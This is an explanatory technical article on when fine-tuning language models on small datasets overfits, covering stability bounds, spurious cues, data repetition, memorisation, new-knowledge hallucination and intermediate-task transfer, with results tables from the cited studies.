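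Alderete and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on models with 400 million weights, using up to 15 seeds per setting. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates. For the encoder, that lead disappeared when they used the same search to choose each method's learning rate, so extra seeds would not have corrected the original comparison.

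## When does fine-tuning on a small dataset overfit?

Fine-tuning on a small dataset is most likely to overfit when the examples teach facts the model didn't know, when they are too few or too alike to show which cues matter, or when the learning rate stays high for many epochs. Repeating a small dataset many times is often safe otherwise. The answer also depends on what "overfitting" means, because researchers use the word for three different problems:

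- Accuracy on held-out examples falls as training continues.
- The loss on held-out examples rises, but the accuracy or judged quality of the answers does not get worse.
- The model does well on held-out examples from the same source, but only by using cues that fail elsewhere. For instance, a film-review classifier might learn that any review mentioning a certain director is positive.

Loss can rise without accuracy falling because accuracy doesn't depend on how confident the model is in a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label of a review a probability of 0.4 and so picks the wrong one. If further training lowers that probability to 0.01, the loss on that review rises from 0.92 to 4.61, but accuracy stays the same because the answer was already wrong. Even if the probability of the correct label rises from 0.8 to 0.95 on each of nine other reviews, the average loss over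 all ten rises from 0.29 to 0.51, while accuracy stays at 90%.

The higher loss still reflects a real problem for anyone who relies on the probabilities, for instance to send doubtful cases to a person.

### Do too many weights cause overfitting?

In *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2022) make the usual argument that fine-tuning often overfits because the model is extremely complex and the training examples are few. BERT-large, for instance, has about 136,000 weights for each training example in RTE. A model with that many weights per example could probably fit random labels, so a low training loss alone does not show that it has learned anything useful.

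A model with far more weights than training examples can overfit, but it doesn't always. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually ends close to them, so it explores few of the possible solutions. BERT-large can be fine-tuned on RTE for 20 epochs, until training loss is almost zero, without losing held-out accuracy. A few hundred trainable parameters can be enough for a task like MRPC. Counting weights also doesn't explain why a model may be far more likely to overfit one dataset than another of the same size.

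Hua and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MRPC, then added random noise to its internal vectors at 5% of their size. The disturbance shrank quickly in the lower layers but became erratic around layers 14 to 20. Models less sensitive to the noise tended to be more accurate. Their remedy, LNSR, adds a penalty for how much the noise changes the output of the higher layers.

### What does a stability bound add?

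*A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (Fu, So and Collier, 2023) studies how much the final weights change when one example is left out of training. This is relevant to overfitting because the omitted example can serve as held-out data. If omitting it barely changes the model, the model's loss on that example is about the same either way, so training and held-out losses should be similar.

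Let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the weights after training on a dataset $S$ of $n$ examples, and $\mathcal{A}(S^i)$ the weights after training without example $i$. For full fine-tuning, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathcal{A}(S^i) - \mathcal{A}(S) \rVert \le \frac{\sqrt{2L\,\lVert w_0 - w_* \rVert / \beta}}{n\left((1-\mu/\beta)^{-1/4} - 1\right)}.$$

Here $w_0$ denotes the pretrained weights and $w_*$ the best weights for the task. $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, and $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. Doubling the number of examples halves the bound, as does cutting either $L$ or the distance $\lVert w_0 - w_* \rVert$ to a quarter of its value. The learning rate doesn't appear because the theorem fixes it at $1/\beta$.

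A second bound covers training only the output layer, on representations that are linearly separable. The proof also requires a learning rate below a certain threshold. One term of the bound shrinks with more examples or a wider margin between labels. The other shrinks with the number of steps $t$, in proportion to $(\log\log t)/\log t$. Longer training makes this kind of model more stable, but slowly, since going from 100 steps to 10,000 reduces the second term by only 27%.

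For full fine-tuning, the bound assumes that the loss reaches exactly zero on every example, which cross-entropy never does, and that it curves upwards in every direction, so that $\mu$ is above zero. A transformer's loss is flat in some directions because some changes to its weights cancel out, so $\mu$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to which factors matter than as an estimate for a real model.

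Fu and colleagues also ran experiments on RoBERTa-base. Scores generally varied less between runs when they used more examples, more epochs or a lower learning rate. The theory suggests this pattern, although the theorems do not bound variation between random seeds. They then compared several remedies on 11 tasks, with ten seeds each.

| Method | Mean score | Average standard deviation between seeds |
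|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.91 | 2.61 |
| LNSR | 66.81 | 2.14 |
| Penalty that pushes the two labels' averages apart | 66.95 | 2.04 |
| 50 output layers, averaged | 67.84 | 2.10 |

The penalty that pushed label clusters apart made the runs more consistent but barely changed the mean score. This is some evidence that wider gaps between clusters alone don't improve accuracy, though the penalty did not control the spread within each label. Most of the gain from averaging 50 output layers came from one dataset, WSC, where the score rose from 54.3 to 61.4.

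### Cues that fail on other data

A model fine-tuned on very few examples can become more accurate without learning which words matter for the task. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned BERT on nine IMDB film reviews, which raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 60.3%. They estimated which words each prediction depended on using Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. The words most strongly linked to negative predictions were common words that don't express opinions. Words like "bad" and "good" became important only with about ten times as many reviews, when accuracy reached 84.7%.

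A classifier that gets 60% on a two-way choice has learned very little, so its reliance on arbitrary words is not surprising. Chen and colleagues found a more worrying result when they trained models on SNLI and tested them on both SNLI and MNLI. The two datasets test the same task, but SNLI's sentences describe photographs, while MNLI's come from many kinds of writing.

| SNLI examples (approximate) | BERT on SNLI | BERT on MNLI | RoBERTa on SNLI | RoBERTa on MNLI |
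|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 63.2% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 42.4% |
| 550 | 69.1% | 38.3% | 77.0% | 54.7% |
| 2,750 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 83.8% | 66.9% |
| 5,500 | 80.3% | 58.8% | 85.4% | 70.5% |

When fine-tuned on 550 examples, BERT was right on more than two-thirds of the SNLI pairs but did little better than guessing on MNLI, where nearly all its predictions used only two of the three labels. Testing only on held-out SNLI pairs would not have revealed the poor performance on MNLI. Using ten times as many examples narrowed the accuracy gap between the two datasets from 31 points to 22 for BERT, and from 22 to 15 for RoBERTa.

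Small datasets don't always have this effect. The version of BERT that scored 84.7% on IMDB scored 88.2% on Yelp reviews, presumably because "bad" and "good" mean much the same in both datasets.

### Can the answers improve while held-out loss rises?

For generative models, held-out loss often starts rising long before the answers stop improving. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports an example from the development of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. Held-out loss rose after the first epoch, but further training still improved both human ratings and the scores of a model trained to predict those ratings.

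Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *LIMA* with only 1,000 examples. They trained a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model for 15 epochs and found that perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, did not track the quality of the model's answers. So they chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts.

A likely reason is that many answers can be good, but the loss measures only the probability the model assigns to one of them. If a mathematics problem has three valid solutions and training makes the model confident in the first, its loss goes up whenever the reference solution is the second or third, even though the model still gets the right answer.

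In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden harms from this kind of training. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples and compared the model after 3 and 10 epochs. After 10 epochs, perplexity on the GSM8K reference solutions was 4.5 times as high as after 3, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 76.4% compared with 75.6%.

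The longer-trained model did worse on less familiar inputs. It averaged 58.1% on six other mathematics and science tests, against 60.2% for the shorter-trained model. When the researchers added a harmless opening sentence to the GSM8K prompts, such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together", it averaged 72.4%, against 74.1%. Both differences are small, and two of the six tests account for most of the first.

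Ruan and colleagues report the same pattern on a much smaller dataset, 300 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Between epochs 2 and 10, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 while accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so neither score is better than guessing, and the steady accuracy means little. Their programming result is more convincing. With 10,000 training examples, the share of problems solved rose from 47.0% to 50.6% while perplexity more than doubled.

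A rising held-out loss can also be a warning that the model will gain less from later reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), extra epochs of SFT raised both the model's scores and its held-out loss, but reduced its later gains from reinforcement learning. *EvoLM* (2025) found a similar pattern with a 1-billion-weight model and 100,000 examples. Scores on tasks similar to the training data levelled off after about eight epochs, scores on other tasks sometimes fell, and too many epochs limited the benefit of reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that longer training makes a model's answers less diverse, as Ruan and colleagues found for the longer-trained model, and reinforcement learning depends on having varied answers to choose between.

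### How often can a model repeat the same examples?

When a model is fine-tuned on long worked solutions, training repeatedly on a small dataset can work much better than training once on a large one. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) used 51,200 single-example updates in every run but varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME, a US mathematics competition. The last column shows how often Olmo3-7B's top prediction for the next token in a training solution was correct.

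| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted correctly (Olmo3-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

The researchers chose each model's learning rate to suit the single-epoch runs, so the comparison should, if anything, have favoured those runs. As repetition increased, Olmo3-7B's held-out loss rose even though its accuracy improved. The model also showed less forgetting on MMLU when trained repeatedly on 200 examples than when trained on new ones for the same number of updates.

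But repeating examples helps only up to a point. Qwen3-4B scored 29.1% with 6,400 examples and 12.4% with 400, which was still higher than its score after a single pass over 51,200 examples. Qwen3-8B's score also fell after 16 epochs.

Much of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer. Single-epoch models completed 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer usually scores zero. If those rates apply to the Olmo3-7B runs in the table, the single-epoch model was right on about 72% of the answers it completed and the 32-epoch model on about 44%. The single-epoch model probably finished easier problems, so its higher rate doesn't show that it reasoned better. But accuracy alone can't show whether a model has improved at reasoning or just finishes more of its answers.

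In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage for repetition, at a larger batch size. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 steps in each run.

| Different examples | Epochs | Batch size | AIME 2024 | Hardest GPQA questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
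| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |

Training on 2,500 examples eight times worked better than a single pass over 20,000. Training on all 20,000 eight times worked better still, but it processed eight times as much text as either of the other runs, so it needed far more compute.

Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on several tests fell early in training, then recovered and rose above the original model's. A researcher who stopped training during the dip could easily mistake it for overfitting.

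### When does a model memorise its training text?

A model trained repeatedly on the same text can learn to reproduce it word for word. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models trained repeatedly on invented documents, mixed with ordinary web text, learned to reproduce the last 50 tokens of those documents exactly. Because the documents were invented, the models could not have seen them in pretraining. The held-out loss fell at first and then rose.

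Repeated passages raise the risk. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the sequences a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model memorised shared many more eight-token strings with the rest of the fine-tuning data than sequences it learned in a similar way but did not memorise. In a collection of company emails, headers and legal disclaimers probably account for much of this overlap, and removing exact duplicates would not be enough to eliminate it.

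When a model copies part of a training passage, this can be an early sign that it will memorise the whole passage. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) tracked models over eight epochs and found that short pieces of a passage often reappeared in a model's output before the whole passage did.

A model can memorise training examples without getting worse at its task, as Olmo3-7B's results with repeated examples show. Memorisation is still a serious problem when the training data are private.

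### Facts the model did not know

The clearest case of accuracy falling with more training comes from teaching a model new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, taking the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time:

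- A fact was "highly known" if the top answer was always correct.
- It was "maybe known" if the top answer was sometimes correct.
- It was "weakly known" if only a random sample was ever correct.
- It was "unknown" if no answer was ever correct.

They then built datasets of about 6,000 questions, each from one category, and tested the trained models on different questions. The early-stopping point was where accuracy on a development set was highest, usually after 5 to 10 epochs.

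| Training facts | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model, dataset size and maximum number of epochs were the same in every row, so neither the number of weights nor repetition alone can explain the difference. Fifty epochs did almost no harm when the model could already recall the facts reasonably well, but training on new facts left it giving wrong answers to nearly half the questions it had originally answered reliably.

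The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues described the pattern with a linear model fitted to results from every epoch:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the dataset and the two $N$s count the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4.2 points. In the actual runs on such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs, a drop of 4.2 points.

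Accuracy also fell on types of questions that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence for another possible explanation, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Both explanations could be true.

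Removing the unknown examples prevented most of the late decline. Relabelling them "I don't know" also worked, but by leading the model to decline some questions. In the half-unknown dataset, accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% at both stopping points. At the early stop, it answered 58.7% of the questions. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 57% without the relabelling, but it also gave fewer correct answers, about 36% instead of 43%.

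These results all come from one model and short factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test longer answers or a mixture of tasks, which are more typical of SFT.

### Does longer pretraining make models more fragile?

Longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on school science questions.

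In experiments with models of 15 to 90 million weights, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. For RTE and TREC, longer pretraining eventually worsened held-out perplexity on the task itself, even with the best learning rate for each model.

A simplified linear network shows how this could happen. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also makes the model more sensitive to later noise, which adds at least $c\sigma$ to the loss, where $c$ depends on the amount of noise. If $c$ is 0.1, a feature of strength 0.5 can lower the loss by up to 0.2 overall, while one of strength 0.05 raises it by at least 0.0025. Pretraining learns strong features before weak ones, so beyond some point every new feature makes the modified model worse.

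Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, put much of the blame on the way pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which leaves the model at a sharper minimum, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a simple rule for the damage:

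$$\text{rise in pretraining loss} \propto s\,d^2,$$

where $s$ is the sharpness in the direction of fine-tuning and $d$ is the distance the weights move. Moving twice as far does four times the damage. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining reduced the sharpness, as did a training method that seeks out flatter minima.

The learning-rate schedule could have affected Springer and colleagues' comparison of OLMo-1B checkpoints, because they came from different points in one schedule. It is less likely to explain the results of their small-model experiments, in which every model finished with a learning rate of zero and fragility still grew with the amount of pretraining text.

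The problem did not appear in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the 1-billion-weight model. If the problem depends on that ratio, the larger models might show the same decline at around 17 trillion tokens, but the experiments did not test this extrapolation.

### What raises or lowers the risk?

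More examples help most when they add variety. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on many subjects, and got better responses than with 2,000 equally polished how-to articles from wikiHow. The two sources also differ in other ways, so variety may not be the only cause. In the same study, adding data without adding variety brought little benefit.

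The effect of wrong answers depends on how much of each training example is wrong. In a classification dataset, a wrong label makes the whole target wrong, and with enough wrong labels some training runs collapse. A long solution with a wrong final answer may still contain thousands of sensible tokens. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% when trained on correct solutions. The test has only 30 problems, so these scores are best treated as equal.

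Ren and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B-Base on NuminaMath, a collection of poorly written solutions, cut its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on short, verified solutions instead raised the score to 40.3%.

A high learning rate and many training steps are most harmful together. Ren and colleagues trained for 16 epochs on 20,000 mathematics examples. When the learning rate peaked at 0.00005 and fell gradually to zero, most scores held steady or kept improving. When it stayed at 0.00005, some scores on other subjects fell late in training. When it stayed at 0.0001, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics. A low rate only delays some effects. Ruan and colleagues found that a rate of 0.00002 led to about the same high perplexity as 0.0002, but took 20 epochs to do so.

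Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on "maybe known" facts, rather than new facts or the most familiar ones. The model learned to answer similar questions more reliably and retained what it already knew well.

When to stop training depends on what the model is for. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on 4,000 examples and found the lowest held-out loss at epoch 2 but the best-rated answers at epoch 11. For long worked solutions, Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping once the model predicts nearly all its training tokens correctly. That rule would be a poor choice for teaching new facts, because fitting every example of those harms the model.

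Task accuracy can drop even when held-out loss falls. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), researchers trained a model to write a person's comment on an issue and label the position it took. The held-out loss fell from 4.35 to 2.51 in the first epoch, but the selected models labelled only 19.5% of positions correctly, compared with 27.8% before fine-tuning. Some answers reached the length limit without giving a label.

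## Does fine-tuning on another task first help a small dataset?

Fine-tuning a model on a larger, related dataset first, known as intermediate fine-tuning, often improves its accuracy on a small one, but an unsuitable first task can do serious harm. The evidence links the gains mainly to fewer failed runs and to knowledge from the first task. Very little of it concerns overfitting, although the usual argument for intermediate fine-tuning is that ordinary fine-tuning tends to overfit small datasets and that training on another task first, or on several tasks at once, overcomes this.

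The larger dataset can come from the same domain as the small one but involve a different task. For example, a model that will judge whether two medical questions mean the same thing might first train on medical questions and their answers. The larger dataset can also involve the same or a similar task in another domain. For example, a model might learn to judge whether one ordinary sentence implies another before doing the same with sentences from medical notes.

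### MNLI first, then RTE

The best-known case uses MNLI and RTE, which both ask whether one sentence implies another. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, trained BERT-large on the two datasets in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on MNLI for three epochs, with a new output layer for MNLI's three labels.
2. Replace that output layer with a random one for RTE's two labels, and restart the optimiser.
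3. Fine-tune all the weights on RTE for three epochs.

They also tried three other first tasks: SNLI (photo captions), QQP (pairs of questions), and spotting sentences in which two to four pairs of words had swapped places. The table shows the best development-set score from 20 runs.

| First task | RTE accuracy | RTE accuracy, 1,000 examples | MRPC accuracy | CoLA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
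| None | 70.0 | 69.0 | 89.0 | 62.1 |
| MNLI | 83.4 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 59.8 |
| SNLI | 80.1 | 79.1 | 88.5 | 57.0 |
| QQP | 74.7 | 71.5 | 88.7 | 56.8 |
| Spotting scrambled sentences | 59.6 | 61.7 | 82.8 | 52.4 |

Training on MNLI first helped RTE a lot, did almost nothing for MRPC, and made CoLA slightly worse. It also made the RTE score depend less on the number of RTE training examples. Cutting them from about 2,500 to 1,000 lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

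The best of 20 runs is a noisy measure. Phang and colleagues also ran the experiment with at most 5,000 training examples per task. RTE has fewer than that, so for RTE this repeated the same experiment. The best run without a first task scored 74.0% instead of 70.0%, while the best run after MNLI again scored 83.4%. The gain is therefore between 9 and 13 points. On the test set, the gain over the score that Devlin and colleagues had reported was 10 points.

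Scores also varied less between random seeds when the model was fine-tuned on MNLI first, largely because fewer runs failed. With 5,000 training examples, the number of failed runs fell from five to one on SST-2, and from two to none on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are. Scores varied less even on CoLA, where the best score went down.

Training on MNLI first improved even the best runs on RTE, so fewer failed runs can't explain the whole gain. When Zhang and colleagues used the corrected version of BERT's optimiser, training on MNLI first still raised the mean RTE score from 69.5% to 81.8%.

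### Which first tasks help, and which hurt?

MNLI and RTE are unusually well matched. For most pairs of tasks, fine-tuning on one first helps the other much less. Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, tested 11 first tasks with 10 target tasks on RoBERTa-large, averaging three runs for each pair. The table shows the change in score compared with fine-tuning on the target task alone.

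| First task | What the model has to do | Training examples | Change on RTE | Average change, ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Explain events in blog posts | 25,588 | +5.1 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best ending for a passage | 39,905 | +4.8 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday-knowledge questions | 9,741 | +3.4 | +1.9 |
| MNLI | Judge whether one sentence implies another | 392,702 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
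| SciTail | The same, for school science | 23,596 | +3.4 | +0.2 |
| SST-2 | Classify film reviews | 67,349 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| QA-SRL | Answer questions about a sentence's verbs | 44,837 | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| QAMR | Answer questions about all its words | 73,561 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| QQP | Spot questions with the same meaning | 363,846 | −2.4 | −7.1 |
| SocialIQA | Answer questions about social situations | 33,410 | −4.3 | −7.9 |
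| CCG | Label each word's grammatical role | 38,015 | −18.2 | −9.9 |

Only 43 of the 110 combinations raised the score. The most helpful first tasks mostly involved reasoning about everyday situations, but SocialIQA, which also does, was one of the most harmful. The size of the first dataset made no consistent difference. The effect also depended on the target task. No first task helped on CB, a set of 250 examples where RoBERTa already scored 99.1 without any prior fine-tuning.

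Some of the largest losses came from failed runs. For example, after training on QQP, RoBERTa's score on a part-of-speech task fell from 98.1 to 0.7. If RoBERTa had just learned nothing useful from QQP, it could still have learned part-of-speech tagging, so QQP must have left the weights in a state from which training failed. With only three runs per pair of tasks, one failed run can also lower the average sharply.

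Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 25 probing tasks to find out what the models had learned from the first tasks. This updates the whole model, unlike an ordinary probe, so the results show how well the model can learn each probing task and not just what its representations already contain.

Most clearly, models that did badly at detecting altered text, such as sentences with two words swapped or one word replaced, also did badly on the target tasks. Detecting these changes is similar to RoBERTa's pretraining task of filling in hidden words, so the harmful first tasks may have made the model forget some of its pretraining. The helpful first tasks left detection scores about the same, and the probes didn't identify a specific skill that made those tasks help.

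Recent work on generative models also points to interference. Li and colleagues tested 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on the other, and the loss was larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. Protecting the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. Li and colleagues didn't then train the model on the other task, which might have recovered more of it.

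### Does the first task have to teach a relevant skill?

A first task can help without teaching the skill it seems to teach. HellaSwag is meant to test common sense, but a machine wrote all its wrong endings. Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, removed the opening passages from the test questions, so that a model saw only the four possible endings. A RoBERTa model trained on the full task still chose correctly 65.0% of the time, evidently because it had learned to recognise machine-written text. Its accuracy was 84.8% with the passages, and guessing would give 25%.

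They then made two simpler first tasks. One was HellaSwag without the opening passages. In the other, the model had to pick the real second half of a Wikipedia sentence over three endings written by GPT-2. Both were competitive with the original HellaSwag on a range of target tasks, including medical text and questions about social situations. Each result covered 36 runs with different learning rates, batch sizes, warm-up lengths and seeds.

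So HellaSwag's benefit probably doesn't depend on common sense. But recognising machine-written text may involve judging whether a passage is coherent, which could itself be useful. We can also learn little from the experiment about MNLI and RTE, where the tasks are almost the same and the benefit to BERT was much larger.

### A better starting point, or just more training?

Another explanation is that the first task moves the weights to a point from which the target task is easier to learn. The best evidence comes from WinoGrande, where a model has to work out what a word in a sentence refers to. With 160 training examples, RoBERTa-large barely learned anything, and Chang and Lu found that even its training loss stayed about constant. It learned much better after a first task. With more WinoGrande examples, the first task improved the best run less, but it still improved the average because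 fewer runs failed.

Comparing average and best scores separates these effects more clearly. Chang and Lu's first tasks included CoLA and a version of HellaSwag with the words of the wrong endings shuffled.

| First task | MedNLI, average / best | WiC, average / best | WinoGrande (about 2,500 examples), average / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +1.3 / +0.2 | +3.9 / −0.3 | −1.6 / −3.8 |
| HellaSwag with scrambled endings | +1.4 / 0.0 | +2.8 / −0.9 | −1.7 / −3.5 |

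On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, fine-tuning on CoLA first raised the average by 3.9 points, but the best run got slightly worse. This would be expected if the first task prevented failed runs without improving the successful ones. On WinoGrande, fine-tuning on CoLA first made results worse.

The number of extra updates doesn't by itself explain why training on another task first helps. In the experiments by Phang and colleagues, three epochs took about 49,000 updates on MNLI and about 310 on RTE. The scrambled-sentence task, with 600,000 examples, took about 75,000 updates, yet training on it first lowered BERT's best RTE score by 10 points. Chang and Lu got noticeable improvements from only 2,000 examples of a first task. Training longer on RTE itself doesn't replace training on MNLI either, since it raised the mean score only to 72.3% in the experiments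 by Zhang and colleagues.

The first task may also arrange the representations in a way that suits the target's labels. After MNLI, for example, pairs where the first sentence implies the second should already be separate from other pairs. RTE's output layer then only has to merge "contradicts" and "neither" into one label. Zhou and Srikumar's cross-task experiment fits this account, since training on one preposition task widened most of the gaps between the labels of another. However, the gain in accuracy was tiny.

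Phang and colleagues proposed a more general explanation for why learning to spot scrambled sentences helped GPT, OpenAI's first generative model, but hurt BERT. GPT classifies a text from the representation of its last token, which pretraining had not trained to summarise a text for a classifier. Almost any classification task might therefore prepare it for RTE. The scrambled-sentence task raised GPT's RTE score from 58.1% to 66.1%, but only when fine-tuning also included GPT's usual next-word loss. Without that loss, the score fell from 57.8% to 56.3%. Preparing the last token for classification is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

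### How do researchers choose the first task?

Trying every first task takes a lot of compute, and one picked at random may lower the score. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) tested 42 first tasks with 11 target tasks, limiting each target to 1,000 training examples. They froze RoBERTa-base and trained adapters, small extra layers inside the model. Of the 462 combinations, 243 improved the score and 203 lowered it. Training first on ANLI, a harder relative of MNLI, raised the RTE score from 65.6% to 84.4%, while training first on SNLI cut the score for finding names in news text from 85.7 to 32.3.

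The other 16 combinations were ties, and 15 of those were on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Those 15 all scored 62.17%, the same as with no first task and exactly the score for always answering "yes", so the models had learned nothing from BoolQ's 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning on ANLI first raised the score to 76.8%, so part of its benefit there was getting the model to learn the task at all.

When the target dataset is small, a first task's similarity to the target task is a better guide than the size of its dataset. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, compared 33 tasks on BERT-base, with 20 runs for each combination that involved a small dataset. MRPC, with 3,700 examples, was the best first task for the small version of STS-B, ahead of MNLI, with 393,000. MRPC and STS-B are both about whether sentences have similar meanings.

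Vu and colleagues found that fine-tuning first on the best task of the same general type raised scores by an average of 47.0%, relative to the score without a first task, when the target had only 1,000 examples. With full target datasets, the average gain was 5.4%. The larger figure probably overstates what a first task adds, because they picked the best first task after seeing the results and trained most tasks for a fixed three epochs. With 1,000 examples and batches of 32, three epochs is only 94 updates, so many of the models without a first task were probably undertrained.

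To predict good pairs in advance, they compared which weights each task relies on. After fine-tuning BERT on a task, they computed

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log p(y_i \mid x_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y_i \mid x_i)^\top$$

over its $n$ examples and kept only the diagonal. Each of these entries is the average squared gradient for one weight, so it is large if small changes to that weight strongly affect the predicted probability of the right label. Two tasks are similar if their lists of entries have a high cosine similarity. This usually picked a first task that helped, and often picked the best one.

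Poth and colleagues found that an approach that needs less computation works well. It turns each dataset's texts into vectors and compares the averages, without training a model on any of the first tasks. With their best methods, trying the three top-ranked first tasks and keeping the best one gives a result that is, on average, within about 1% of the best possible choice.

Transfer can work in only one direction, which a symmetric similarity score can't show. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) found such pairs of tasks in two families of generative models adapted to specialised text. It recommends measuring the effects directly, and 24 trial runs were enough to find a mixture of tasks that beat training on all of them. *TaskWeb* (2023) uses known transfer results instead of a symmetric score. If task A helps task B, and a few examples suggest that B helps the new target, then A is a good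 candidate too.

The effect also depends on the model and the type of target task. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, greatly improved Gemma 3 4B's performance on other tasks but had small or sometimes negative effects on Qwen 2.5's. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), text-generation tasks benefited from almost any earlier task, while performance on some classification tasks got worse after certain earlier tasks.

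### Mid-training

Developers of generative models now often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and SFT. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it uses less data and computing power than pretraining but more than the training that follows. The data usually include more code, mathematics or instructions than ordinary web text. Mid-training is larger in scale than intermediate fine-tuning, and its data usually still include some general text.

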